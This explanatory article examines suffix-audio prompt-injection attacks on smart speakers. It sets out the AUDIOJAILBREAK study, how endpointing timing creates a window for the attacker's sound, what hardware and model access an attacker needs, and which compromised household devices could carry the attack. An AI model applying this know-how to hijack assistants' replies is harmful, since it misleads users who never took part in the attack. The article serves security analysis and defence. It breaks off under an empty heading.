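# Audio attacks on smart speakers that play a sound when the user stops speaking

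## What is the attack, and who is its victim?

A suffix-audio attack takes over one exchange between a person and a voice assistant by playing a short sound just after the person stops speaking. Suppose a woman asks her smart speaker how many stars there are in the Solar System. A second device, which an attacker has left in the room, detects that she has stopped speaking and plays its sound. The smart speaker records the question and the sound together. The assistant then gives her a reply that the attacker chose beforehand, without knowing what she would ask, instead of the correct answer, which is one star, the Sun.

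The question about the stars comes from a real test. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) put it to GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial OpenAI model that takes speech as input. When they followed the question with a plain spoken instruction to say something else, the model still answered correctly. After they used a computer to alter the recording of that instruction, the model gave the reply they wanted instead of answering the question. This is a selected example, and the attack worked on between 13 and 34 per cent of questions against this model, depending on which other model the researchers had used to prepare the sound. A question counted as a success if at least one of ten tries worked. The researchers did not attack a household product, and the smart speaker in their apparatus served as the attacker's loudspeaker.

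### The speaker and the model behind it

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a network connection, through which people talk to a voice assistant. Most smart speakers stay idle until they detect a wake word, a fixed name or phrase that signals a request is coming. An attacker who wants to start a conversation has to get past the wake word, but one who adds a sound to the end of a user's question doesn't, because the user has already woken the assistant. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, addressed the first case with noise computed to make a model output its own wake phrase followed by a command. They concede that their test leaves out the separate wake-word detection of a real product. Chen, Song and colleagues point out that newer audio models may not use a wake word at all, in which case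 neither attack depends on one.

An audio-language model is a large language model (the kind of system that runs text chatbots) that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Engineers build assistants around these models in two ways.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the question, a text-only language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The language model receives only the words. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, notes that transcription removes information such as intonation. The stages run one after another, which adds delay, and a mistake in the transcript carries through to the reply.

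In an end-to-end system, the language model processes representations of the sound itself instead of a transcript. Some models turn the sound into long lists of numbers, which they process alongside the numbers that represent text. Others cut the sound into segments and assign each segment an entry from a fixed vocabulary, so that the model can process pieces of sound much as it processes pieces of words. Both methods give the language model more of the original sound than a transcript would, including sound that an attacker has prepared. The attack in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* targets end-to-end systems.

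It is hard to tell from the outside which design a given household speaker uses. *VISAGENT* (2026) describes conventional voice services as typically cascaded. Speed is now a weaker reason to abandon cascades, because *Conversation Coach* (2026) cites analyses in which well-tuned ones reach competitive speeds and keep an advantage in reasoning over text. Even knowing the design would not fully predict how a speaker behaves. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built to match them, and found that Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its matching cascade while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. Those comparisons used ordinary speech and background noise, so a model that behaves like a cascade on a clean question might still respond to a computed sound that a transcriber would have dropped.

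Adversarial audio is sound computed to make a model respond in a way that its audible content would not explain. In the Solar System test, both versions of the added recording started from the same spoken instruction, but only the computed one changed the answer. Before audio-language models existed, researchers used adversarial audio to make speech recognisers produce false transcripts and to make systems that identify people by voice produce false matches. When the target is a language model, the attacker aims to change the reply itself. Adversarial audio that comes after the user's prompt and reaches the model as part of the same input is called suffix audio.

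### Two kinds of attacker

Chen, Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker by how much of the prompt each controls. The strong adversary controls all of it, usually because the attacker is the user. For example, someone who wants instructions for financial fraud, and knows that the model will refuse a direct request, submits a recording designed to get round the refusal. No one else takes part in the conversation, and the attacker receives the forbidden answer. Sadasivan and colleagues remark that for this reason people often dispute how much wider harm such attacks do.

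The weak adversary can only add sound after another person's spoken prompt, and does not know what that person will say. "Weak" describes this limited access and is a poor guide to the harm, because the reply goes to someone who asked for something else and had no part in the attack. The woman in the kitchen is the victim, unlike the would-be fraudster. In the main experiments, the attack forced a rude refusal, which would make the assistant useless to her (security researchers call this denial of service). In further tests, it made models produce insults and false medical claims.

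The adversary is "weak" in that it lacks knowledge of the user, and most of the attack's design follows from that. In most of the tests, it had complete access to the target model's internals; GPT-4o-Audio was the exception.

The attacker has to prepare the sound before the user asks anything, so one recording must work after any question, whether about stars, recipes or train times. Chen, Song and colleagues call this property universality. Because the attacker cannot know the question, they can hardly plan a subtly wrong answer and have to settle for a reply that works in any conversation, such as a refusal, an abusive remark or bad advice on a subject of their choosing. A user who asks about the Solar System and hears a get-rich-quick tip will notice that something has gone wrong, but may well blame the assistant.

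The attacker also does not know when the question will come or how long it will be. Many earlier attacks overlaid the speech with a disturbance computed to match it moment by moment, which is impossible before the speech exists. Earlier attacks on speech recognisers had partly solved this with sounds that work at varying points in an utterance, but those sounds have to finish before the speaker does. Chen, Song and colleagues reasonably rejected this approach because people who hear another sound over their own voice tend to stop and start again. Their sound instead plays after the user stops speaking, so it does not need to be aligned with the speech, a property they call asynchrony.

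Playing the sound after the user stops speaking requires detecting when the speech has ended. The second device in the kitchen does this with voice activity detection, software that decides many times a second whether a microphone signal contains speech. The gap between the last word and the sound will vary slightly each time, and the attack must also tolerate this.

The victim is also in the room. A sound played in someone's kitchen has to pass through the air, with that room's echoes, and the person standing next to the loudspeaker can hear it. She may repeat her question or look for the source of the noise. An attacker working alone on a laptop doesn't need to care what a recording sounds like.

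### Jailbreak or prompt injection

The name *AUDIOJAILBREAK* classes the attack as a jailbreak, which people often confuse with prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a language model produce what its developers trained it to withhold. According to OpenAI's *Prompt injections*, the term "prompt injection" comes from the idea that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, could mislead a model by slipping instructions into the conversation. FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025), a security company's blog post, describes a typical case in which an attacker writes a forum post instructing language models to send people to a malicious website. A user whose assistant reads the forum then gets the bad link.

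Sources differ on how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, applies the term to any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, whether or not a human could perceive the prompt. It therefore treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", says the two are different. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on the structure of the input. Prompt injection needs trusted and untrusted text joined together, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*,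 distinguish the two by who the attacker is. In their account, a jailbreaker is the user and controls the whole input, while the attacker in what they call auditory prompt injection is an outsider who can reach only part of the input and has to work in the user's presence.

By that last test, the kitchen attack is clearly prompt injection. It also nearly meets Willison's test, in which untrusted text from a user is joined to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer. The difference is that in the kitchen the user's question is the trusted part, and the untrusted part is the attacker's sound. The microphone records both together, and nothing in the recording marks where the question ends and the attacker's sound begins.

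The argument for calling the attack a "jailbreak" is that it overrides the behaviour the developers intended. When the forced reply encourages self-harm or violence, the attack also gets past the model's safety training, which is what the word ordinarily means. The term fits the main experiment less well, because there the model refused to answer a harmless question. No developer wants that, but it is hard to say which safety rule it breaks. Chen, Song and colleagues include such refusals by counting unhelpful replies among the violations that their attacker seeks.

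Both names are defensible, but they lead a defender to focus on different people. Much of the work against jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and tries to limit what that user can obtain. Here the user asked about the stars, and a filter that checks her question for malice will find none. It is more useful to detect that part of the input did not come from her.

### Where the idea comes from

Putting the hostile part at the end comes from attacks on text. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes a chatbot comply with a written request when added to the end of it. Chen, Song and colleagues name this attack as the inspiration for their suffix. They kept the position but used sound instead of text and produced it differently.

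Their paper first appeared in May 2025. It briefly mentions a device that waits for the user to finish speaking, as an example of how the weak adversary might operate in practice. The researchers then built one to measure how quickly it could respond. They also note that an attacker might not need to play sound in the room. If an assistant draws on an outside database or software tool, an attacker who had tampered with that source could use it to supply the extra audio.

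*AUDIOJAILBREAK* presents its attack as the first audio jailbreak that works for a weak adversary, and says that all earlier ones assumed full control of the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues, a different group despite the shared surname, instead credit Bagdasaryan and colleagues with an earlier study of third-party injection by sound, a proof of concept on two models. They also class *AUDIOJAILBREAK* among the attacks that require full access to the user's spoken instruction, which is true of its strong adversary but not of its weak one, who by definition never alters what the user says.

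The two groups have different situations in mind. The outsider in the later paper tampers with audio that the user, or an assistant working for the user, passes to the model, such as a meeting recording or a music clip, and can be far away when the user opens it. Sadasivan and colleagues come closer to the smart-speaker case, since their attacker plays noise through the air near an innocent person's device. But that noise is meant either to wake and command the assistant by itself or to play underneath the user's speech and spoil it.

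*AUDIOJAILBREAK* introduced an attack that waits until the user has finished speaking. The user wakes the assistant and asks the whole question undisturbed, then the attacker tries to add a sound to the same input before the assistant stops accepting audio. The attack depends on this short interval, and the assistant's software sets its length.

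## How does a voice assistant decide that the user has finished?

Most voice assistants decide that a user has finished by measuring how long the user has been silent. They tell speech from silence with voice activity detection (VAD), the same kind of software that the attacker's device uses. A second step, endpointing, uses the VAD results to end the user's turn, usually after a set length of silence. Until then, the assistant treats everything the microphone picks up as part of the question, including an attacker's sound.

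### Detecting speech

VAD software cuts the incoming sound into short frames and estimates the probability that each one contains speech. The manual for Praat, a program that phoneticians use to analyse recordings, describes one such detector in *speech activity detection with Silero VAD*. In this detector, each frame holds 512 measurements of the sound, taken at 16,000 a second, so it lasts 32 milliseconds (ms). A trained model gives each frame a probability between 0 and 1.

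The software then has to turn these numbers into stretches of speech. If its only rule were to count every frame above 0.5 as speech and every other frame as silence, the result would flicker between the two, because the probability can dip in the middle of a word. For example, people close their lips to say the "p" in "happy", which briefly stops the sound.

Praat smooths out these dips by making it harder to end a stretch of speech than to continue one. With the standard settings, a stretch starts at the first frame with a probability above 0.5 and ends only when the probability has stayed below 0.35 for at least 100 ms, which is a little over three frames. If three successive frames score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, all three count as speech because the middle score is still above 0.35. Praat also discards stretches of 250 ms or less and joins any two that are less than 200 ms apart.

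Praat can go back and join two stretches because it has the whole recording, but a voice assistant has to decide while the person may still be talking. Together AI's *voice activity detection* describes a similar method for live transcription that uses a probability for each frame, a threshold, and rules about gaps and minimum lengths. Smoothing causes delay in live use because software can't tell that a gap has lasted 100 ms until 100 ms have passed.

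Raising the threshold makes the detector less likely to mistake noise for speech but more likely to miss quiet speech. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* suggests that a higher threshold might work better in noisy surroundings. A basic detector of this kind estimates whether speech is present without checking who is speaking, so a voice from a television can register as speech just like the user's.

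### Waiting through silence

People pause mid-sentence to breathe or to find a word. An assistant that replied at the first silent frame would interrupt almost everyone, so endpointing adds a timer. LiveKit makes software for building voice assistants, and its *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* describes a method in which the timer starts when the detector stops finding speech. If the silence reaches a threshold that the developer has chosen, the turn ends and the language model can start its reply. If speech returns first, the turn continues.

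A short threshold produces quick replies but cuts people off when they pause. A long one lets them pause but delays every answer, even to questions spoken without a pause, because the assistant can't tell whether a question is finished until the time is up.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen asks, "How many stars are there in the Solar System?" and pauses for 300 ms after "there". The table shows what happens with thresholds of 200 ms and 500 ms. In this example, frames are 20 ms long to keep the arithmetic simple, and the detector classifies every frame correctly.

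| Frames | Time (ms) | Sound | 200 ms threshold | 500 ms threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0–1,200 | "How many stars are there" | Timer at zero | Timer at zero |
| 61–70 | 1,200–1,400 | Silence | Timer reaches 200 ms; turn ends | Timer reaches 200 ms |
| 71–75 | 1,400–1,500 | Silence | Turn already over | Timer reaches 300 ms |
| 76–115 | 1,500–2,300 | "in the Solar System?" | A new turn, if the assistant still accepts speech | Timer returns to zero; same turn |
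| 116–125 | 2,300–2,500 | Silence | Timer reaches 200 ms; second turn ends | Timer reaches 200 ms |
| 126–140 | 2,500–2,800 | Silence | Turn already over | Timer reaches 500 ms; turn ends |

With the 200 ms threshold, the language model receives only "How many stars are there" and may start telling her about the Milky Way while she is still speaking. The 500 ms threshold lets it receive the whole question, but it can't start replying until half a second after her last word.

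In the 500 ms column, an attacker's sound could join the question between 2,300 and 2,800 ms. Suppose the sound starts at 2,400 ms. If the assistant's detector classifies it as speech, the timer returns to zero and the turn stays open until half a second after the sound ends. If the detector classifies it as noise, the timer keeps running, and the turn includes only the part that arrives before 2,800 ms. The attacker's device also needs part of that 500 ms window to detect that the question has ended.

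### How long assistants wait by default

Companies that sell real-time voice interfaces publish their settings for developers. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers live conversation with its Gemini models, gives a default wait of about 800 ms and recommends 500 to 800 ms. Google warns that a wait of 100 to 200 ms splits one utterance into fragments at natural pauses, as in the left-hand case above. The model then loses the connection between them and replies less well. At 2,000 ms or more, users notice the delay.

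OpenAI's sample configuration sets the wait to 500 ms. *Bad output when turn detection is not capturing complete thoughts*, a post on the company's forum, also gives 500 ms as the default, which the developer who wrote it found too short. The developer was using the interface to answer automated telephone menus, and the model often interrupted with a wrong response after receiving only a fragment such as "What is your?" Doubling the wait to 1,000 ms reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

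By default, a session that uses LiveKit's *turn detector* waits between 0.5 and 3.0 seconds after speech stops to confirm that the turn has ended.

Developers can change all of these values, and some probably do so by accident. Google says in its guide that a wait of 100 ms is too low, but uses that value in the guide's sample code. Anyone who copies the sample without adjusting it gets an assistant that interrupts people and leaves an attacker very little time.

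A developer can also move the decision from the company's servers to the user's device. Google supports one arrangement in which software on the device detects the end of speech and signals the server, which then skips its own wait. If developers turn off the server's detection altogether, Google recommends that the device wait for at least 500 ms of silence. Two products built on the same model can therefore give an attacker different amounts of time. The published defaults apply to applications that developers build with these interfaces, and a household speaker may use another value.

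### Using meaning and intonation

A silence timer treats every pause the same, although people can usually tell a finished question from a hesitation. Newer systems add a turn detector, a model that estimates whether the user has more to say and adjusts the wait accordingly.

OpenAI offers a method that uses the user's words to judge whether they have finished. It gives a definite statement a high probability of being finished, so it doesn't need to wait. If the user trails off, it allows more time. OpenAI's *Client Secrets* gives "uhhm" as an example of trailing off and notes that this mode can be slower to respond. Developers can also choose how eagerly the assistant takes its turn.

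Words alone often don't show whether the user has finished. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* (June 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a voice agent, "I would like to order one large pizza". The customer might stop there, or might pause and add "and a garlic bread". The transcript at the pause is the same in both cases, but the delivery differs. A rising pitch often means that more is coming, and a falling pitch often means that the speaker has finished.

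LiveKit's newer detector therefore works from the sound itself and uses intonation, pitch and rhythm as well as meaning. The full version also uses the assistant's last message. As LiveKit points out, "Seven" is a complete answer to a question about the number of guests, but only the start of an answer when the assistant has asked for a phone number. With this detector, the default range falls to between 0.3 and 2.5 seconds. A plainly finished question, such as the one about the stars, should get a wait near the bottom of that range. That leaves an attacker less time than a fixed wait of 500 or 800 ms would, although a hesitant question leaves more.

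These detectors still make mistakes. In LiveKit's benchmark, its full model wrongly cut users off at a rate of 9.9 per cent when the assistant had to respond within 300 ms on average, and 4.5 per cent when it had 600 ms. The closest competitor LiveKit names scored 12.9 per cent at 300 ms. LiveKit has published the test data and software, so others can check the figures, but it chose the test and sells the product that scored best. It also describes the problem as solved for assistants built on its software, which is too strong a claim given these error rates.

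### Whether the microphone stays open

If the attacker's sound misses the wait, the result depends on whether the assistant is still accepting audio.

Some assistants stop accepting speech at the endpoint until the user wakes them again. Amazon's *SpeechRecognizer 2.3* describes this design as it stood in April 2024, for manufacturers who build Alexa into their devices. After the wake word, the device streams sound to Amazon's servers. When the servers detect the end of the user's speech, they send an instruction that makes the device close the microphone. They can also send it as soon as they have identified what the user wants. The device still has to monitor the room for its wake word, but it no longer sends the room's sound to the servers as part of the request. A sound played after this point can't be added to the user's request and would have to trigger the wake-word detector to start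 a new one.

Some Alexa devices have a button that the user holds down while talking. These devices stop recording when the user releases the button instead of using the silence timer, so someone who lets go promptly leaves no gap for a sound to fill. Amazon also lets users turn on a tone that plays when the device stops capturing sound.

An assistant can also reopen the microphone briefly for a follow-up. If a user asks for a timer without giving a length, for example, the assistant needs to ask how long and listen for the answer. Amazon handles such cases with an instruction that opens the microphone without a wake word and sets a time limit. If no reply begins within the limit, the device goes back to waiting for its wake word. An assistant could open a similar window after every answer, so that the user can carry on the conversation. An attacker who played a sound during this window would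 not need the wake word. The sound would reach the assistant as a new turn, not as a suffix to the user's question, because the user would already have heard the genuine response.

In a full-duplex design, the assistant keeps accepting sound while it prepares and speaks its answer. This lets the user interrupt, which is called barge-in. When the detector finds new speech during an answer, Google's server cancels and discards the rest of that answer, and the session keeps only what the server had already sent to the user's device. The server also drops any pending requests to outside software. OpenAI lets the developer choose whether new speech interrupts an answer. Barge-in doesn't require a permanently open microphone, since Amazon's *SpeechSynthesizer 1.3* also lets users interrupt Alexa's spoken replies.

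Chen, Song and colleagues argue that a late sound can still succeed because of barge-in. They say that modern audio-language models keep taking in audio after the endpoint, and that a sound arriving then makes the model interrupt or adjust its reply. They cite another work for this and report no test of it at that point in their argument. Google's documentation supports part of the claim, because new speech does stop the answer in progress. But the claim doesn't hold for all voice assistants, since a device that closes its microphone takes in no more audio.

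Even if the microphone is still open, a sound played after the endpoint may not have the same effect as one played before it. According to an answer in *Live API / Realtime / Audio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the interface treats speech after the endpoint as a new turn. The model would then receive the woman's question as one turn and the attacker's sound as another, possibly with part of an answer in between. Chen, Song and colleagues computed their sound to work when it follows the question within a single input. It may also work as a separate turn, but success within a single input doesn't establish that. Their description better fits a model that processes one continuous stream without dividing it into turns.

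### Why echo cancellation doesn't remove the attacker's sound

An assistant that listens while it speaks will pick up its own voice. Without correction, the detector would classify that voice as speech and the assistant would keep interrupting itself. Echo cancellation is the usual remedy, and it might seem to offer some protection against an attacker's loudspeaker too.

The sound at the microphone is a sum of three parts:

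microphone signal = user's speech + echo of the assistant's own output + every other sound in the room

The device has an exact copy of the sound it sends to its loudspeaker, but the room changes that sound before it reaches the microphone. Some of it arrives directly, and some arrives later and fainter after bouncing off walls and furniture. The software has to estimate these delays and changes in loudness by comparing the copy with the microphone signal, and it updates the estimate as people and objects move. It applies the estimate to the copy to predict the echo, then subtracts the prediction from the microphone signal. If the prediction is good, the user's speech and the other sounds in the room remain.

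Echo cancellation does not remove the user's voice or a sound from another device, because the assistant has no copy of either from which to predict an echo. If the attacker's sound came through the assistant's own loudspeaker, the assistant would have a copy and could remove much of it.

The attack's timing makes echo cancellation even less relevant. The assistant usually has not started replying when the attacker's sound begins, so its loudspeaker is silent and there is no echo to subtract.

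## What hardware, software and access does the attacker need?

In the room, the attacker needs a microphone that picks up the user's voice, software that detects when the user stops speaking, a stored sound, a loudspeaker within range of the assistant, and a way to run all of this unattended. An ordinary phone contains the necessary hardware. Making the stored sound takes much more work, but the attacker does this beforehand on a different computer, possibly months earlier.

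### Equipment in the room

The microphone is the easiest requirement to meet. Detecting speech is easier than transcribing it, so a signal too poor to transcribe may still be good enough. Chen and colleagues cite work in which detectors remained effective at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the background noise has ten times the power of the speech. They don't report testing their own device with that much noise.

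A home may also contain more microphones than its owner realises. *Samsung TVs without mics may listen through soundbars, researcher says* (Bradbury, 2026) reports one researcher's claim that a Samsung television with no microphone of its own may listen to the room through a connected soundbar or Bluetooth microphone. If the claim is right, checking a product for a built-in microphone isn't enough to rule out that it can listen.

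The attacker can use ordinary speech detection software, but getting the timing right is harder. With their own device, Chen and colleagues measured an average gap of 25 ms between the end of the user's prompt and the start of the sound. That is shorter than one 32 ms frame of the detector in Praat, so it leaves no time to check whether the user has finished the question or only paused for breath.

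A device that responds in 25 ms should often interrupt people mid-sentence. Chen and colleagues reply that this rarely happens, because modern detectors wait for, say, 500 ms of silence. But a device that waits 500 ms can't also respond in 25 ms, and an assistant with the same threshold would have ended the turn by then. They also argue that the attacker's device can wait about as long as the assistant does, or less. Waiting about as long leaves almost no time to play anything, and waiting much less causes interruptions again. Adding a turn detector, as they suggest, would help, although LiveKit's error rates show that turn detectors also mistake pauses for endings.

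A speech detector also can't distinguish speech addressed to the assistant from other talk. In a kitchen where two people are chatting with the radio on, a device that relied on speech detection alone would play its sound after any remark followed by a pause, and the household would soon look for the source. Chen and colleagues describe no step that separates questions to the assistant from other talk. An attacker in the room can do this by ear, but an unattended device would need another method.

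Storing the sound takes very little memory. Chen and colleagues tested sounds lasting half a second to five seconds. Five seconds of uncompressed audio, at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, takes up 160 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photograph. The device can play the sound without running or contacting a language model.

The attacker can also use an ordinary loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues played their sound through a consumer smart speaker and recorded it with a phone, whereas some earlier attacks on speech recognisers needed special emitting hardware. Their attack succeeded less often as the distance increased from one to three metres, so a sound played from a television in the bedroom is unlikely to work well against an assistant in the kitchen.

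Finally, the attacker needs a program that starts the playback when the detector finds the end of a question, and that keeps running while the attacker is elsewhere. Writing it is a small task for someone who owns the device. If the device belongs to the victim, the attacker first has to find a way to run software on it, or at least to use its microphone and loudspeaker remotely.

### Preparing the sound beforehand

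To compute the sound, the attacker needs a copy of a suitable model that they can run and inspect, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Someone who can only send questions to a model and read its answers doesn't have this access. Chen and colleagues had this access to eight open models, which anyone can download.

Two other open models in the study could not be attacked directly, because they use a fixed vocabulary of sounds and the researchers could not do the exact calculations their method needed on models of that design. For these two, and for GPT-4o-Audio, whose parameters OpenAI keeps private, they prepared sounds on one of the eight models and tried them on the new target, with uneven success. An attacker targeting a commercial speaker would also have to prepare sounds on an open model similar to the speaker's, usually without knowing much about the speaker's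 model. The company can also replace its model at any time, and a sound that worked before may then fail.

The computing is affordable. Chen and colleagues used a machine with one data-centre GPU, the kind of processor companies use to train and run large models. They report an average computing time of 154 seconds but don't say which sounds that average covers. In their tests, a sound meant to work after any question took twenty times as many rounds of computation as one made for a single known question, and each round had to process several questions instead of one. If the average mostly reflects sounds made for a single question, a sound that works after any question, like the one for the woman in the kitchen, would take hours. The delay would matter little, because the attacker can make the sound long before going near the victim.

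The attacker needs no recordings of the victim. Chen and colleagues prepared their sounds using everyday questions from a public collection, and note that attackers could also speak the questions themselves. Each sound is made to produce one reply, so an attacker who wants the assistant to give bad financial advice and also insult the user has to prepare two sounds.

Preparing the sound takes someone who can run and modify a large model. The finished sound is a file that anyone can copy and play, so the person who puts the loudspeaker in the kitchen could have got it from somebody else and have no idea how it works. If a working sound for the right assistant exists, skill is a weaker barrier than it looks.

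### A household member or visitor

Chen and colleagues name a malicious household member as one possible attacker. This person doesn't have to break into anything, because they own the equipment. They can see which assistant the family uses, put a loudspeaker close to it and plug it in. If they are in the room, they can also hear that a question is for the assistant and start the sound by hand, so they don't need speech detection. They would have to be quick, since the assistant may wait only half a second, but people can often tell from the wording that a question is about to end.

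A visitor has less time and freedom. A dinner guest could bring a phone or portable speaker, but continuing the attack after they leave requires leaving behind a device with a power supply where nobody will find it or ask about it. If the family finds it, they have physical evidence and few people to suspect.

Public places suit this kind of attacker better. Chen and colleagues describe someone with a portable speaker standing near an information kiosk, such as one that gives directions or flight times. The attacker doesn't need to leave equipment behind, and the people who use the kiosk don't know one another. However, the attacker still has to stand close by and play a sound that passers-by may notice.

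### A remote intruder

Chen and colleagues also mention an attacker who plays the sound through a compromised device in the home. They did not demonstrate this, since they controlled all the equipment in their test. Other researchers have shown, in work unrelated to suffix audio, that outsiders can gain control of household audio products.

The most useful device for this attack is a second one near the assistant, because an intruder who controlled the assistant's own speaker could play a false answer through it without influencing the model. For the suffix attack, the second device needs its own microphone and loudspeaker and must be in the same room.

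Three disclosures are relevant to whether an intruder could get one. The company Oligo Security found a group of flaws, which it named AirBorne, in AirPlay, Apple's system for sending sound and video to other devices. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium disclosed WhisperPair, a family of attacks on Bluetooth accessories that use Fast Pair, Google's one-tap pairing feature. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warned the public about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet (a network of infected devices that criminals control remotely) that the security company HUMAN had investigated earlier.

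| | AirBorne | WhisperPair | BADBOX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant devices | Speakers and receivers that support AirPlay | Bluetooth earbuds, headphones and speakers | Mainly Android TV boxes; also projectors, tablets and picture frames |
| Microphone access | Yes, where the device has one | Yes, where the device has one | Not reported |
| Playback | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Where the attacker has to be | On the same network | Within Bluetooth range; tested up to 14 metres | Anywhere, through the internet |
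| Fix | Apple has released updates; other makers' products may still be at risk | Update from the accessory's maker; may not exist for every device | No single update; the FBI suggests disconnecting suspicious devices |

AirBorne comes closest to meeting all the requirements in the room. On non-Apple speakers and receivers that use Apple's AirPlay software, the flaws let an attacker run their own programs without any action by the owner. Such a program could in principle handle both detection and playback on the speaker itself. Oligo Security lists playing music and listening to nearby conversations among the possible results. According to *Airplay devices hackable*, a security warning from the German university RPTU, Oligo's public demonstration only put an image of the researchers' choosing on a Bose speaker's display. The university says the same method should also allow playback and eavesdropping.

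The attacker has to be on the same network as the speaker, which for most homes means knowing the Wi-Fi password. However, Oligo Security points out that a device infected on public Wi-Fi could later carry the attack onto another network, so a laptop infected in a café could bring it home. Apple has fixed the flaws in its own products and in the software it supplies to other manufacturers, but Halfacree notes in *Oligo Researchers Warn of Serious "AirBorne" Security Vulnerabilities in Apple's AirPlay Ecosystem* that devices from those manufacturers may still be at risk. Oligo Security estimates that tens of millions of third-party audio devices support AirPlay, but it doesn't say how many remain unpatched.

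With WhisperPair, the attacker connects a laptop or phone to someone else's accessory without permission. The KU Leuven researchers did this in a median of 10 seconds without physical contact, and could then record through the accessory's microphone and play sound through it at high volume. The detector and the stored sound would most naturally stay on the attacker's laptop, which has to remain within Bluetooth range, so the attacker is someone like a neighbour or a person in a parked car. The user's voice has to travel to the laptop over Bluetooth and the attacker's sound has to travel back, which adds delay when the attacker may have only half a second.

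A Bluetooth speaker with a microphone is much more useful to the attacker than headphones. Headphones have a microphone near the wearer's mouth, but a smart speaker across the room is unlikely to pick up the sound they play into the wearer's ears. ChannelNews' *Security Flaw in Bluetooth Headphones Could Let Hackers Listen In* counts at least 17 affected headphones and speakers from 10 brands, but doesn't say how many are speakers. Malwarebytes' *WhisperPair exposes Bluetooth earbuds and headphones to tracking and eavesdropping* (2026) lists Sony, JBL and Google among the brands.

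The KU Leuven researchers told Google about the problem in August 2025, and Google rated it critical. Google says it has patched its own earbuds. For other brands, the owner has to install an update from the accessory's maker, if there is one. Updating the phone is not enough, because the flaw is in the accessory. iPhone users with a vulnerable accessory are exposed too.

BADBOX 2.0 gives criminals access to the most devices, but there is much less evidence that they could use it for this attack. Some devices are sold with the malware already installed, and others get it from apps downloaded during set-up. The FBI estimates that millions of devices are infected. The original BADBOX had infected only tens of thousands, according to The Record's *Off-brand IoT devices are still vulnerable to BadBox botnet, FBI says*, and German police had disrupted it before the second version appeared. EFF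 (2025), a digital rights group whose researchers came across the malware themselves, found it mostly on Android TV boxes.

Neither the FBI nor HUMAN reports that the operators listened through microphones or played sounds. HUMAN does say that in the original BADBOX, the operators could install new apps or code on infected devices without the owner's permission or involvement. If this is also true of the second version, they could try to use any microphone or loudspeaker the device has. A tablet normally has both. A TV box can play sound through the television, but it may have no microphone that picks up the room.

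So far the operators have used these devices to make money. HUMAN identified four groups behind BADBOX 2.0, whose activities included advertising fraud and selling access to victims' internet connections, which made other criminals' traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. HUMAN says they gave up the advertising fraud after the company's countermeasures made it less profitable, so they would probably need a financial incentive to make a stranger's assistant give rude answers.

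Well-known smart speakers seem to be harder targets than cheap TV boxes. In Mail.ru's *Эксперт Дащенко*, a Russian news report, Vladimir Dashchenko of the security company Kaspersky says criminals could in theory take over a smart speaker, but rarely do because manufacturers encrypt data and issue regular updates. A repair specialist quoted in Tiền Phong's *Bị nghe lén, theo dõi từ chính thiết bị trong nhà*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, says sophisticated attacks of this kind usually target important people. Both are informed opinions, and neither expert gives figures.

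### The hardest requirement for each attacker

For a household member, the hardest thing to obtain is a sound that works on the family's assistant. They already own everything else or can buy it in a shop. Someone with the skill and a rented GPU could prepare the sound directly if the assistant runs on an open model of the right design. If it runs on a private commercial model, they have to rely on a sound made for a different model. A visitor has the same problem, and also has to hide a device in the home if the attack is to continue after they leave.

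The hardest requirement for a remote intruder targeting a particular victim is that the victim owns a vulnerable product with a microphone and a loudspeaker, keeps it within a few metres of the assistant, and hasn't installed the update. The intruder can't arrange any of this and may not be able to check it from outside.

A botnet operator who will accept any victim has better odds, because among millions of infected devices, some probably have the necessary microphone and loudspeaker and are near a voice assistant. The operator would still have difficulty with the sound, because those homes will contain assistants from several companies, and a recording prepared for one model may not work on another.

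## Why can a sound played after the question change the answer?

A late sound can change the answer because the model doesn't start its reply until it has received the whole input. If the attacker's sound reaches the assistant before the endpoint, the model receives the woman's question about the stars and the sound as one recording. It bases its reply on the whole recording, so the last second can influence the first word of the reply as much as the question does.

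### One recording with one label

The software around a chat model adds text labels to the input to mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Chen, Song and colleagues explain that a spoken assistant adds any such text internally, and the user supplies only sound. The label for the user's turn therefore covers the whole recording, including the attacker's sound.

The recording may still contain clues, such as a change of voice. But a model would have to learn to ignore what follows that change, and this would sometimes be the wrong response in a family kitchen where, for example, a child might finish her mother's question.

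Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to an unclear boundary between instructions and data. They consider it especially pronounced in audio, because one recording can contain both a request and the material it refers to. Someone who asks "What's this song?" while the song is playing wants the assistant to treat her words as instructions and the music as data to analyse.

An attacker can sometimes exploit this with ordinary speech. Chen, Song and colleagues found that some unaltered recordings of a spoken instruction changed the reply, although the one in the Solar System test did not. In other tests, the attack worked even though the audible content of the sound was unrelated to the forced reply. The influence therefore doesn't depend on the model understanding an instruction in words.

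### How the first words affect the rest

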